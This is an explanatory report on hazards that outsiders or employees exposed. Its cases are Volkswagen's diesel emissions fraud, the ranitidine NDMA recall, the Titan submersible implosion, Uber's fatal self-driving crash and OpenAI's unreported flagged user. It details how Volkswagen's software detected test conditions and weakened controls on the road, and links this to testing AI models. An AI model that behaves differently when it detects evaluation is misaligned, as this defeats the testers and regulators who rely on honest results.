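Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help form ozone and fine particles. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the EPA, which requires results from a standard laboratory test. In the test, a driver follows a published sequence of speeds with the car's wheels turning on rollers, called a dynamometer, while instruments sample the exhaust. The NOx limit for the cars in this case was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.04 grams per kilometre.

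The Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* includes a statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted as true in January 2017. According to that statement, the company's engine supervisors realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel that met the new American NOx limit and that enough Americans would want to buy. Their engineers instead borrowed an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, and wrote software that recognised the published test sequence, known in American regulations as a *defeat device*. The car ran its emissions controls properly during a test but weakened them on the road, where NOx sometimes reached 35 times the limit.

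Audi's engineers used a related trick in a larger engine, which cleaned its exhaust by injecting a urea solution. The car injected less of the solution outside tests. A proper dose would have required more frequent servicing and a bigger tank, which would have left a smaller boot.

A Volkswagen engineer gave the first internal warning on 17 May 2006, emailing colleagues that the Audi function was "pure" test-beating and could "absolutely not be used" in the American project in that form. That autumn several engineers took their objections to the supervisor in charge of the engine department, who decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. His successor made the same choice after another argument in October 2007.

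In 2012 parts began failing in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was keeping some cars in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. Two supervisors who heard this explanation told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. The engineers then made the cars start in road mode and had the software check whether the steering wheel was being turned, which doesn't happen on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed the new version in customers' cars during maintenance visits and told regulators and owners that the update was an improvement.

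### The road tests

European researchers had driven diesel cars with portable instruments on board and measured NOx at four to seven times the European limits. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, and it thought diesels sold under the stricter American rules would prove it (Carder, Besch and colleagues, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, 2016). It was not looking for fraud. The ICCT asked for proposals in November 2012. A team at West Virginia University suggested a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received $69,387.

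The team had planned to work around its own campus and in northern Florida, but had to go to southern California to find suitable cars. There it could use the certification laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, and compare its road measurements with official laboratory figures.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) identified their three test cars only as A, B and C in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. Carder and colleagues later named them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. The researchers rented the Jetta and the BMW from agencies and got the Passat from a private owner. They scanned all three for fault codes and found none. Then they loaded each car with analysers and gas bottles and drove it over five routes, including Los Angeles motorways, a mountain road that climbed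 about 1,000 metres, and the centres of San Diego and San Francisco.

| Car | NOx control | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetta | A trap that stores NOx | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Passat | Urea injection | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Urea injection | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route |

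The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as it had in the laboratory. This was hard to explain innocently, because the researchers began the road tests with warm engines, while the laboratory test includes a cold start, when a diesel normally pollutes most. The portable equipment was also hard to blame, because the team had run the Passat in the laboratory with both the portable and the laboratory instruments. The BMW showed that a diesel could stay within the limit in ordinary traffic.

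The researchers also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches at a steady motorway speed. This pattern could easily suggest an exhaust system that struggled with hills and stop-start driving. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing and cautioned that their conclusions applied only to the three cars.

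### Sixteen months of answers

The team presented its data at a workshop on 30 March 2014 and submitted the final report on 15 May. Some Volkswagen employees had learned of the results in March and recognised the cause. The engine department formed a task force to answer regulators' questions, and supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In late April the task force told a quality supervisor what fines per car the company might face if the Americans found out about the software.

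CARB, working with the EPA, ran its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions. In October 2014 Volkswagen staff told CARB officials that driving patterns and technical problems explained the difference. In December the company announced a voluntary recall, one of several "fixes" it offered without mentioning the software. In March 2015 Audi employees assured CARB that the larger engine did not have the same problem, and CARB approved the new models the next day.

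The regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 cars, which would have kept them off the American market. On 18 August 2015 supervisors approved a script that would continue the concealment at a meeting with CARB the next day. An employee ignored the script and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted using the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA announced it publicly on 18 September.

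Between the August and September meetings, an in-house lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should check what they had. Several took this as advice to delete their files. About 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi destroyed thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

The hazard became public in a limited way in spring 2014, when anyone at the workshop could learn that some diesel cars on American roads were extremely dirty. Owners did not learn that their own cars were affected until September 2015, more than nine years after the engineer's email. Much of the internal evidence became public in the plea agreement 16 months later. According to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*, the company pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017. It paid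 a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

At least some of the engineers knew that the software was improper. They objected in 2006 and again before the steering-wheel change, but to supervisors, not to regulators. The employee who departed from the company's script spoke to officials who already had the measurements and were refusing to accept the company's explanations, which probably made it easier to confess.

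### Deaths without names

In 2015 researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated that the extra pollution Volkswagen's cars in the United States had emitted by then would cause about 59 early deaths, with a plausible range of 10 to 150. They thought repairing all the cars by the end of 2016 could prevent about 130 more. A related study in 2017 attributed about 1,200 early deaths across Europe to the cars Volkswagen had sold in Germany.

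The researchers calculated these numbers rather than counting patients. They multiplied the extra NOx per kilometre by the distance the cars had travelled, used an atmospheric model to calculate how much ozone and fine particle pollution this added in each area, and applied death rates from earlier research on people living in polluted air. Each step adds uncertainty, which is why the American range is so wide.

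The people who died would have had heart or lung disease, which also kills many people who never lived near a busy road. About 18 million Americans died of all causes over the same seven years. Even with perfect medical records, no one could identify which 59 would have lived longer. The harm was therefore never visible, and no cluster of cases would have led a doctor to Volkswagen.

When the EPA announced the violations, it linked NOx pollution in general terms to asthma attacks and premature death. In the same statement, reproduced in the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, it told the owners of about 482,000 cars that they could keep driving and that the violations were not "a safety hazard". This was more or less true for individual drivers, since the pollution was spread over everyone.

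The compensation nevertheless went to the owners, who could show a financial loss because they had bought cars that Volkswagen advertised as "clean diesel". Somebody with asthma living beside a motorway could not show such a loss. Volkswagen agreed to spend about $11 billion on compensating customers and on a fund to reduce NOx pollution.

### Valisure's test

Valisure was a small online pharmacy in New Haven, Connecticut, that tested the medicines it sold. In June 2019 it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it had found N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen, in ranitidine, best known as Zantac. In September Valisure filed a public petition for a recall. Its chief executive, David Light, told MedPage Today that the problem was the drug itself, "an unstable molecule" that could break down into NDMA. If so, the problem affected every manufacturer's tablets,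 not just a batch contaminated at one factory.

Valisure reported more than three million nanograms of NDMA per ranitidine tablet, compared with the FDA's acceptable daily intake of 96 nanograms. The figure was badly inflated because Valisure's method heated samples to about 130°C, which turned ranitidine into NDMA inside the instrument. The FDA called the method unsuitable and recommended one that worked at lower temperatures. According to PharmTech (2019), the agency also had to acknowledge that methods it had recommended for finding NDMA in blood pressure drugs did not suit ranitidine, which makes Valisure's mistake more understandable.

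Valisure had also tested ranitidine in simulated stomach fluid at body temperature, and detected NDMA only after adding a lot of nitrite, a preservative used in cured meat. The FDA's own simulated stomach tests did not produce NDMA. When the agency measured tablets with a lower-temperature method, it found thousands of times less NDMA than Valisure had, though some tablets still exceeded the daily limit for NDMA.

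A second laboratory then tested the drug at more ordinary temperatures. In a January 2020 petition, Emery Pharma (2020) described a preliminary study in which ranitidine generated significant amounts of NDMA when warmed. Unlike the heat in Valisure's oven, this was heat that tablets could encounter in lorries, warehouses and bathroom cabinets. The FDA ran further tests and found that NDMA built up even in normal storage, and faster in warm conditions. On 1 April 2020 it asked manufacturers to withdraw all ranitidine from the American market.

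Valisure was wrong about how much NDMA the tablets contained but right that the molecule was unstable. The FDA discredited the petition's most striking number within weeks but spent six months on the petition. If it had stopped after discrediting that number, it might have been some time before anyone outside the companies looked at the effect of storage.

### The study from 1982

In 1982 Richard Tanner, a scientist at the British company Glaxo (later GSK), mixed ranitidine with nitrite and found that NDMA formed. Glaxo did not give the study to the FDA. The study became widely known in February 2023, more than three years after Valisure's petition, when Bloomberg Businessweek described it in an investigation based partly on records from the lawsuits.

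GSK's defence is that Tanner used far more nitrite than a human stomach would contain, so the result revealed little about patients. The Italian researcher Silvio de Flora had already reported in *The Lancet* in 1981 that ranitidine combined with nitrite in acid produced substances that caused mutations, and regulators could have followed that up. But they could not evaluate the manufacturer's experiment, or ask for one with less nitrite, without knowing that it existed. The experiment also concerned a reaction in the stomach, while the FDA withdrew the drug because of what happened to it in storage. According to Claims Journal's *Delaware Court Sides With Zantac Makers on Cancer Claims* (2025), claimants have argued that the makers knew about the storage problem too.

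### Did ranitidine harm anyone?

The best early evidence that patients' bodies turned ranitidine into NDMA came from a 2016 Stanford University study, which reported a huge rise in the NDMA in volunteers' urine after one dose. The researchers retracted the paper in 2021 because their laboratory method might have created NDMA from the drug in the samples, as Valisure's had. That year FDA scientists published a trial in which 18 healthy volunteers took ranitidine and, on other days, a placebo. The drug did not raise the NDMA in their urine. A 2023 comparison of more than a million people in several countries found that ranitidine users had about the same cancer rate as people taking similar heartburn drugs.

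These results do not rule out a small effect. NDMA causes cancer in animals, old or overheated tablets contained more of it than fresh ones, and researchers running large patient studies can't easily tell who took the old or overheated ones. Tens of thousands of people have sued, but they have common cancers, none of which points to ranitidine. If vinyl chloride had caused only common cancers like these, its hazard would have stayed hidden.

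To win, a claimant needed experts who could show that ranitidine could cause the cancer in question. In December 2022 Judge Robin Rosenberg, who was handling the federal cases in Florida, rejected all the claimants' experts on five cancers and dismissed the claims that depended on them. In a separate ruling she dismissed the claims against generic manufacturers because federal law requires them to use the same label as the brand-name drug, so they could not have added a warning, as Verus' *The Latest Updates on Zantac & Ranitidine Litigation* explains.

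Most of the other claimants had sued in Delaware, with a new set of experts. In May 2024 a trial judge there let the experts testify. She held that they could rely on research about NDMA instead of ranitidine, and that they did not have to establish how large a dose was dangerous, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's summary, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Trial Court Decision on Zantac Expert Testimony*. Both points matter because plenty of research shows that NDMA is dangerous, but much less shows that ranitidine delivers enough of it to cause harm. In July 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed her decision, saying that a trial judge must act as "the gatekeeper of expert testimony".

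By then GSK had agreed, in October 2024, to pay up to $2.2 billion to settle about 93 per cent of its cases in state courts. At the time, the trial judge's ruling still stood and juries might have heard the experts in some 75,000 cases. The size of the settlement reflects that risk and is poor evidence that the drug caused cancer. Sanofi, which also sold Zantac, said it settled to avoid the expense and distraction.

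In April 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed the remaining cases because the claimants could not prove causation without experts. The order covered about 80,000 lawsuits, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2026). GSK said there was "no consistent or reliable evidence" that ranitidine increases the risk of any cancer, according to Insurance Journal's *Zantac Suits Tossed by Delaware Judge for Flawed Cancer Link* (2026). The claimants' appeal against Judge Rosenberg's decision was still open in May, according to Tavrn's *Zantac Lawsuit Update* (2026).

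Cases also continue in Philadelphia, where claimants' lawyers tried to remove the judge before a key ruling because of a link between his wife and a defendant. O'Brien (2026), in *Phila. judge declares recusal issue over in Zantac cases*, reported that in November the judge declared the dispute over.

Courts have found the evidence that ranitidine caused harm too weak to put before a jury, but that doesn't prove the drug was safe. Valisure's petition exposed a real chemical defect before anyone had established that it injured patients, and it may not have injured any. Patients lost relatively little when the drug was withdrawn, because other heartburn drugs were available and the FDA had found no NDMA in several of them. Withdrawing a medicine with no substitute on the same evidence would have been a much harder decision.

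### What outside testing requires

Outsiders can test a product only if they can get hold of it. The West Virginia team rented two of the cars it tested, and Valisure stocked ranitidine. Neither needed the manufacturer's permission, and the manufacturers had no chance to prepare special samples. An unreleased AI model is as closed to outsiders as a reactor unless its developer gives them access.

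Outside testers also need something to measure, and preferably an official limit to compare it with. A NOx reading of 1.5 grams per kilometre means little to most people, but "35 times the limit" is newsworthy. Regulators had already set limits for NOx and NDMA because they knew the substances were dangerous. A tester with no idea what to look for would have had a harder time, and a hazard that depends on a rare combination of events may never show up in a test. Testers also need to check their instruments. West Virginia compared its equipment with CARB's, which made its results harder to challenge, while the companies still cite Valisure's oven to dispute its findings.

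Volkswagen's software complicates the picture because it was written to perform well when tested. For years regulators ran a test whose exact sequence they had published. On-road testing was required for heavy lorries but not for passenger cars. Carder and colleagues proposed "surprise" test sequences that regulators would change from time to time. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency added screening for defeat devices in September 2015, a week after the public announcement.

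Outside testing also needs a funder. The ICCT spent less than $70,000 on a study that cost Volkswagen billions, but it received no share of the penalties. It had an unrelated policy reason to commission the work. Valisure had a commercial interest. HBW Insight's *Online Pharmacy Stirs Ranitidine Controversy With Petition To Halt Sales* (2019) reported that Valisure urged the FDA to require independent chemical testing of medicines. Valisure also sued GSK under a law that rewards private parties for exposing fraud against the government, and GSK agreed in 2024 to pay $70 million to settle the suit.

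Companies cite testers' financial interests to attack their results. When the West Virginia laboratory later tested two Fiat Chrysler diesels, the company said that a claimants' law firm appeared to have commissioned the work and that the researchers would not discuss their methods, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. A refusal to discuss methods would be a serious problem, but a law firm's funding is weak evidence against the results, because manufacturers rarely pay outsiders to look for faults and most people who do pay have some reason for wanting the answer.

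## The Titan submersible: a warning given to a regulator five years before the deaths

The Titan was a small submersible that took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down in the North Atlantic. It imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people aboard. More than five years earlier, David Lochridge, the former director of marine operations at its operator, OceanGate, had told OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, that the vessel was dangerous. OSHA never began its investigation of his complaint. In the Tokyo Electric case, Japanese officials took two years to act on Sugaoka's letter, but the cracks were made public before they hurt anyone.

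### Why engineers doubted the hull

Titanium and steel are the proven materials for withstanding the pressure at such depths. OceanGate, a company in Everett, Washington, built the Titan's hull from a carbon-fibre cylinder about 2.4 metres long, glued to titanium ends. Carbon fibre is much lighter than metal. That suited Stockton Rush, the company's co-founder and chief executive, who wanted to carry five people at a time without paying for a dedicated support ship.

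The material consists of thin layers of fibre bonded with resin. Manufacturing can leave small gaps, called voids, or patches where the layers have separated, called delaminations. Each dive squeezes these flaws on the way down and releases them on the way up, so they can grow until the hull fails. A hull may therefore be weaker on its eleventh dive than it was on the ten it survived.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) found that OceanGate had never properly analysed how many dives its hull could survive. The company relied instead on sensors that detected cracking sounds and measured how the hull deformed. Lochridge objected that the sounds might come only milliseconds before an implosion. A University of Washington engineer later testified that such data could help a company decide between dives whether to retire a hull, but that the system was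 not designed to predict a sudden failure during a dive.

### What classification would have checked

A *classification society* is an independent body that publishes engineering rules for vessels and certifies those that meet them. One such society, the American Bureau of Shipping, had classed OceanGate's first submersible, the Antipodes. If OceanGate had sought classification for the Titan, engineers who did not work for Rush would have reviewed its pressure hull, viewport and test results, and could have refused to certify it.

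It would also have continued after the vessel was built. An engineer from the American Bureau of Shipping testified that a carbon-fibre hull should be stored indoors at a controlled temperature and humidity. OceanGate left the Titan uncovered in a car park in St John's, Newfoundland, from July 2022 until the following February, in temperatures that fell to about −17°C. The storage company had quoted $1,750 for a cover.

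Rush could have submitted to this scrutiny in 2019, when OceanGate asked about registering the Titan in the Bahamas. The Bahamian authorities replied that they required submersibles to be classed, and never heard from the company again.

### The inspection report

Rush asked Lochridge, an experienced submersible pilot, to inspect the Titan before the engineers handed it over to Lochridge's department, and the inspection began in December 2017. Lochridge's report for OceanGate, dated 18 January 2018, described voids and delaminations visible in pieces cut from the ends of the hull. A strong light held behind one piece shone through the gaps. He warned that repeated changes in pressure could separate the layers, and asked for a scan of the hull and its glued joints before anyone dived in it.

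Lochridge had already raised his concerns in conversation, and he wrote that he was making the report "so there is an official record in place". OceanGate told him that no equipment could scan so thick a hull. The next day he argued his case for two hours with Rush and other managers. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, Rush said Lochridge's idea of how to work correctly was "fundamentally opposite" to his own. OceanGate dismissed Lochridge within days.

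Lochridge also learned at the meeting that the viewport's maker would not certify it for the planned depth of 4,000 metres. He gave the certified depth as 1,300 metres in court and as 1,000 metres in his emails to OSHA. Investigators did not identify the viewport as the probable point of failure.

Lochridge acknowledged in court that he was not an engineer. He had inspected the Titan's first hull, which OceanGate replaced before taking anyone to the *Titanic*, so his report did not predict the flaws in the hull that imploded. But the first hull did crack 16 months after he wrote the report.

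### From a safety warning to an employment case

Lochridge wrote to OSHA on 6 February 2018. Emails released from its files (OSHA, 2018) show that he sent the inspection report and said that paying passengers did not know of his concerns. The agency assigned the case to its whistleblower programme, which decides whether an employer has unlawfully punished a worker. An investigator took just over two weeks to determine whether any law OSHA enforces covered Lochridge, and chose the Seaman's Protection Act, which forbids retaliation against seafarers who report safety violations.

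The Coast Guard had authority over the vessel itself. On 26 February the OSHA investigator emailed a Coast Guard official about the complaint, and on 7 March told Lochridge that the Coast Guard had been notified. The BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower* also reports that OSHA passed on his concerns in February. But Coast Guard investigators who searched their systems after the implosion found that the official had never received the email, although other OSHA messages to the same person had arrived. Lochridge did not contact the Coast Guard himself, and he had little reason to after being told in March that it had been notified.

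That month OceanGate asked him to drop the complaint and pay $10,000 in legal costs, according to the BBC. OSHA's case file (2023) contains a draft lawsuit against him and his wife, also dated March. On 25 June OceanGate sued them in federal court, alleging fraud, breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets. It also accused him of sharing confidential information with OSHA.

The OSHA investigator saw the lawsuit as "a big red flag", because companies sometimes sue critics to frighten them into silence. Washington State had no law against such lawsuits at the time, because its supreme court had struck down the old one in 2015 and legislators did not replace it until 2021. The investigator also had a backlog of other cases and never started work on this one, even after both sides had sent in their evidence.

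The Lochridges countersued in August for wrongful dismissal. The dispute ended in a settlement, and on 13 December 2018 Lochridge withdrew his complaint, citing the emotional toll of the legal battle and the lack of progress at OSHA. In August 2019 OSHA sent the Coast Guard two lists of whistleblower cases. One listed the OceanGate case as "Open" and the other as "Settled Other", and nobody at the Coast Guard followed up.

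### The experts' letter

Other submersible specialists discussed their doubts about OceanGate at a conference in February 2018. More than 20 of them signed a letter to Rush, dated 27 March, warning that the company's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe and urging him to follow established industry practice.

The Marine Technology Society, a professional body, decided that its rules did not allow it to send the letter, but Rush received a draft. He telephoned the chairman of the society's submersibles committee to complain and said he was leaving the society, but the chairman replied that he had never paid to join.

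The signatories had more expertise than Lochridge and less to lose, because Rush could not fire them. But they wrote to Rush, whose judgment they doubted, and he was free to ignore them. The Coast Guard's account contains no sign that the group took its concerns to a regulator.

### A crack that customers did not hear about

In April 2019 the owner of another submersible joined a test dive in the Bahamas and heard noises like gunshots from one area of the hull. He emailed Rush that part of the hull might be breaking down. On 29 May a pilot shone a torch behind the inner lining and found a crack about four feet long.

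OceanGate did not report the crack to its customers, the authorities or any classification society. It had already taken deposits for dives to the *Titanic* that summer, and it wrote to those customers that it had cancelled the dives because the support ship's operator had withdrawn. The operator had withdrawn, but the letter left out that the submersible could no longer reach the wreck. A former trainee pilot told investigators that employees had instructions to keep the crack secret. In July, OceanGate dismissed its engineering director, who had refused to approve the expedition.

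OceanGate then built a second carbon-fibre hull by a different process and reused the titanium ends. It tested this hull on 11 dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before taking passengers to the *Titanic* in 2021. When it advertised the Titan's record, it included the 49 dives made with the old hull.

On 15 July 2022 people aboard heard a loud bang as the Titan neared the surface at the end of its 80th dive. The sensors recorded a lasting change in how the hull deformed under pressure, and investigators concluded that layers of the hull had separated. OceanGate had the readings but did not analyse them properly, and the Titan dived again four days later. By the 2023 season the company had no engineering director who might have refused to approve the dives.

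The hull gave way at about 3,350 metres on Titan's 88th and last dive. Rush was piloting, with a *Titanic* expert and three paying passengers aboard. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that the failure probably began either in the glued joint at the front or in the carbon fibre near it. Lochridge had asked for scans of the glued joints and the carbon fibre in the first hull.

### What was public before 2023

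The Titan's hazards surfaced only partly before the deaths. Some of the strongest evidence was available to anyone who knew where to look, and some never left the company.

| Evidence | Date | Who could see it before the implosion |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection report | January 2018 | OceanGate's managers and OSHA |
| Complaint to OSHA | February 2018 | OSHA and OceanGate |
| Experts' letter | March 2018 | The signatories, their colleagues and Rush |
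| Lochridges' countersuit | August 2018 | Anyone who looked up the case |
| Crack in the first hull | May 2019 | OceanGate and people it told |
| Fatigue in the first hull | January 2020 | Readers of a technology news site |
| Changed sensor readings | July 2022 | OceanGate |

The countersuit was the most revealing public document. In *Defendant/Counterclaim Plaintiffs' Answer to Complaint, Affirmative Defenses, and Counterclaims*, Lochridge and Lochridge (2018) described the flaws in the hull samples, the missing tests, the viewport's low rating and OceanGate's refusal to pay for classification, and said that passengers would not be told any of this. These were one side's allegations, but the countersuit quoted the inspection report and appeared nearly five years before the deaths.

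By a strict reading of the dates, the hazard and part of the internal evidence became public in August 2018. But the general press discovered the filing only after the Titan had disappeared. Fortune (2023) and NDTV (2023) reported its contents on 21 June, while rescuers were still searching. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* lists the full inspection report as released on 17 September 2024, during the hearings.

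In January 2020 Rush told the news site that tests had shown fatigue in the first hull and that it could no longer go below 3,000 metres. A careful customer could have learned from this that carbon fibre had already worn out under pressure once. According to the Coast Guard's summary, the article did not mention the crack.

Passengers also signed a waiver that called the Titan "experimental" and listed death among the risks. OceanGate usually emailed them a draft beforehand and had them sign after they had paid and travelled to the port. Although they knew the trip was dangerous, they did not know that the previous hull had cracked or that the readings from the current one had changed, and they needed that information to judge how dangerous it was.

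### Rush's defence

Rush was open about his dislike of outside rules. He claimed that classification societies held back innovation and that regulators lacked his technical knowledge. In a 2021 television interview he said he wanted to be remembered as an innovator and added, "I've broken some rules to make this." He seems to have believed in the vessel, since he piloted many of its dives, including the last.

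The Coast Guard's findings partly support the argument. Its guidance on passenger submersibles dated from 1993 and limited the vessels it certified to depths of 150 feet, or about 46 metres. Industry leaders told investigators that this limit discouraged new ventures and might tempt operators to work outside the rules. A company with a sound design for a deep passenger submersible would have struggled to get it certified in the United States.

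But a new design needs more testing than a familiar one, and OceanGate did less, rejecting tests of thick carbon-fibre samples because of the cost. It also called its passengers "mission specialists" to make them look like crew, and the Coast Guard found that Rush had obtained his mariner's licence by overstating the Titan's size. In 2017 a Coast Guard reservist who worked for OceanGate warned Rush that the planned dives would be illegal. The reservist testified that Rush said he would register the vessel in the Bahamas, operate in international waters and, if the Coast Guard ever confronted him, buy a congressman.

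### Why the warning changed nothing

The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that the deaths were preventable and attributed them mainly to OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering practice. A separate investigation, the NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), also found the company's engineering process inadequate. The Coast Guard called the lack of a timely OSHA investigation and the poor communication between the two agencies a "missed opportunity". It thought early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon its plans.

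Similarly, Lochridge testified that OSHA might have prevented the tragedy if it had looked into his concerns, according to Fortune (2024). He told GeekWire that the agency's staff "were handed everything".

The authority he reached was considering whether OceanGate had treated him unfairly. Even a prompt ruling in his favour would not in itself have stopped the Titan from diving, because it would have settled a dispute about his job. To change what happened, the warning had to reach officials who would treat it as a report of a dangerous vessel and had the power to keep it from diving.

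The Coast Guard had that power in February 2018, when OceanGate was testing the first hull in a marina in Everett, but it might not have used it. It had no submersible specialists, and its local offices had made inconsistent decisions about OceanGate's earlier vessels, with some allowing dives that others would have forbidden. Rush might also have responded to an inspection by moving the tests abroad sooner. An OSHA investigation would therefore not necessarily have saved the five people, though an official visit would at least have forced OceanGate to explain the missing tests to someone it could not dismiss.

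OSHA now sends such complaints to a shared Coast Guard mailbox that staff monitor in rotation, so a single lost email should no longer hide a case. The investigators also recommended a formal agreement between the agencies for handling retaliation complaints that reveal an urgent danger. Their most far-reaching proposal would require American submersibles carrying anyone besides the owner to meet, and keep meeting, the standards of a recognised classification body. An operator would then need approval before taking passengers, whether or not an employee had complained.

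## Uber and OpenAI: staff warnings made public after deaths

David Lochridge took his warning about the Titan to a regulator. Employees at two companies developing artificial intelligence took their concerns to executives instead, and the public heard about them only after people had died. In March 2018 a manager at the ride-hailing company Uber warned that its self-driving test cars kept having collisions. In June 2025 staff at OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, debated whether to tell Canadian police about a user who had described gun violence.

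### Miller's email

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, tested modified Volvo SUVs on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software drove the car while an employee in the driver's seat, called the operator, watched the road and took over if something went wrong.

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group, emailed the head of the unit, its vice president for software, and five other executives and lawyers. The Information, a technology news site, later published the email. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the technology or the operators' poor behaviour. He said a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February and the fleet was hitting something every 15,000 miles.

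According to Smart Cities Dive, Miller also wrote that operators had to take control every one to three miles, and that Uber had been slow to investigate several incidents, including one in which a car drove along the pavement. He thought the operators were poorly trained and complained that they were rarely fired for repeated infractions. Fortune (2018) reported that he urged the unit to establish "a culture rooted in safety".

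Engineers expect experimental cars to need human help often. If a person must step in every few miles, safety depends on that person paying attention, so Miller's complaints about the operators were at least as serious as his collision figures.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the Sunday evening after Miller sent the email, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

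The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and as a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had not designed it to consider pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it not to brake hard when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, and relied on the operator to step in. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its software was driving.

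The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly with her judgment impaired by drugs. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. It had also cut the crew from two operators to one, giving the remaining operator more to do and leaving nobody to notice a lapse. These findings support Miller's criticism of how Uber managed its operators.

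Investigators also learned of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor rear-end collisions, but one car drove into a bollard beside a cycle lane. Miller's email implies about 14 damaged cars in February 2018 alone, so he was probably counting more broadly, perhaps including damage done while a person was driving.

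The email became public on 10 December 2018, days after news that Uber had confidentially filed for an initial public offering. Miller had left Uber in March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). The Information had checked his claims with current and former employees. Uber, which was preparing to resume road tests, replied that its team was focused on "safely and responsibly returning to the road", according to BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*.

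The hazard became public when Herzberg died, and the internal evidence became public just under nine months later. Miller's email may not have been the first internal warning, since Uber had been recording collisions for 18 months.

### What Uber changed

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, monitored the operators' attention in real time, and left the Volvo's warning and braking systems on while its own software was driving. It also planned a safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. The NTSB thought these changes reduced the danger but wanted Uber to finish that system.

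None of the changes required new technology. Uber had used two operators before, and Volvo had fitted the braking system at the factory.

The NTSB also recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, evaluate developers' reports on their own safety and make these reports compulsory. Submitting them was voluntary at the time. The NTSB asked Arizona to require a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators before permitting any tests, and to have experts review it. By November 2019, 20 months after Herzberg's death, Arizona had created no such process.

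### The flagged account

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers examined it. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

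On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed two relatives at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge. About 25 other people were injured, and the attacker died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the police after learning of the attack. By 21 February it had confirmed that it had banned the account without referring the user to the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The *Journal*'s account of the staff debate came out the same month.

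The first internal warning came eight months before the first victims died, and the public learned of it within weeks of their deaths, whereas Miller's email took almost nine months to come out. OpenAI has confirmed the basic facts, but the company and its critics still disagree about who made the decision and why.

### The threshold and the case for it

A company spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the user's activity had not met OpenAI's standard for contacting police, which was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, put it slightly differently in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, writing that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

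A test for planning is harder to meet than a test for risk, because someone can be dangerous without typing out a plan. O'Leary's letter suggests that this difference mattered, as OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria to allow for users who never mention the target, means or timing of an attack.

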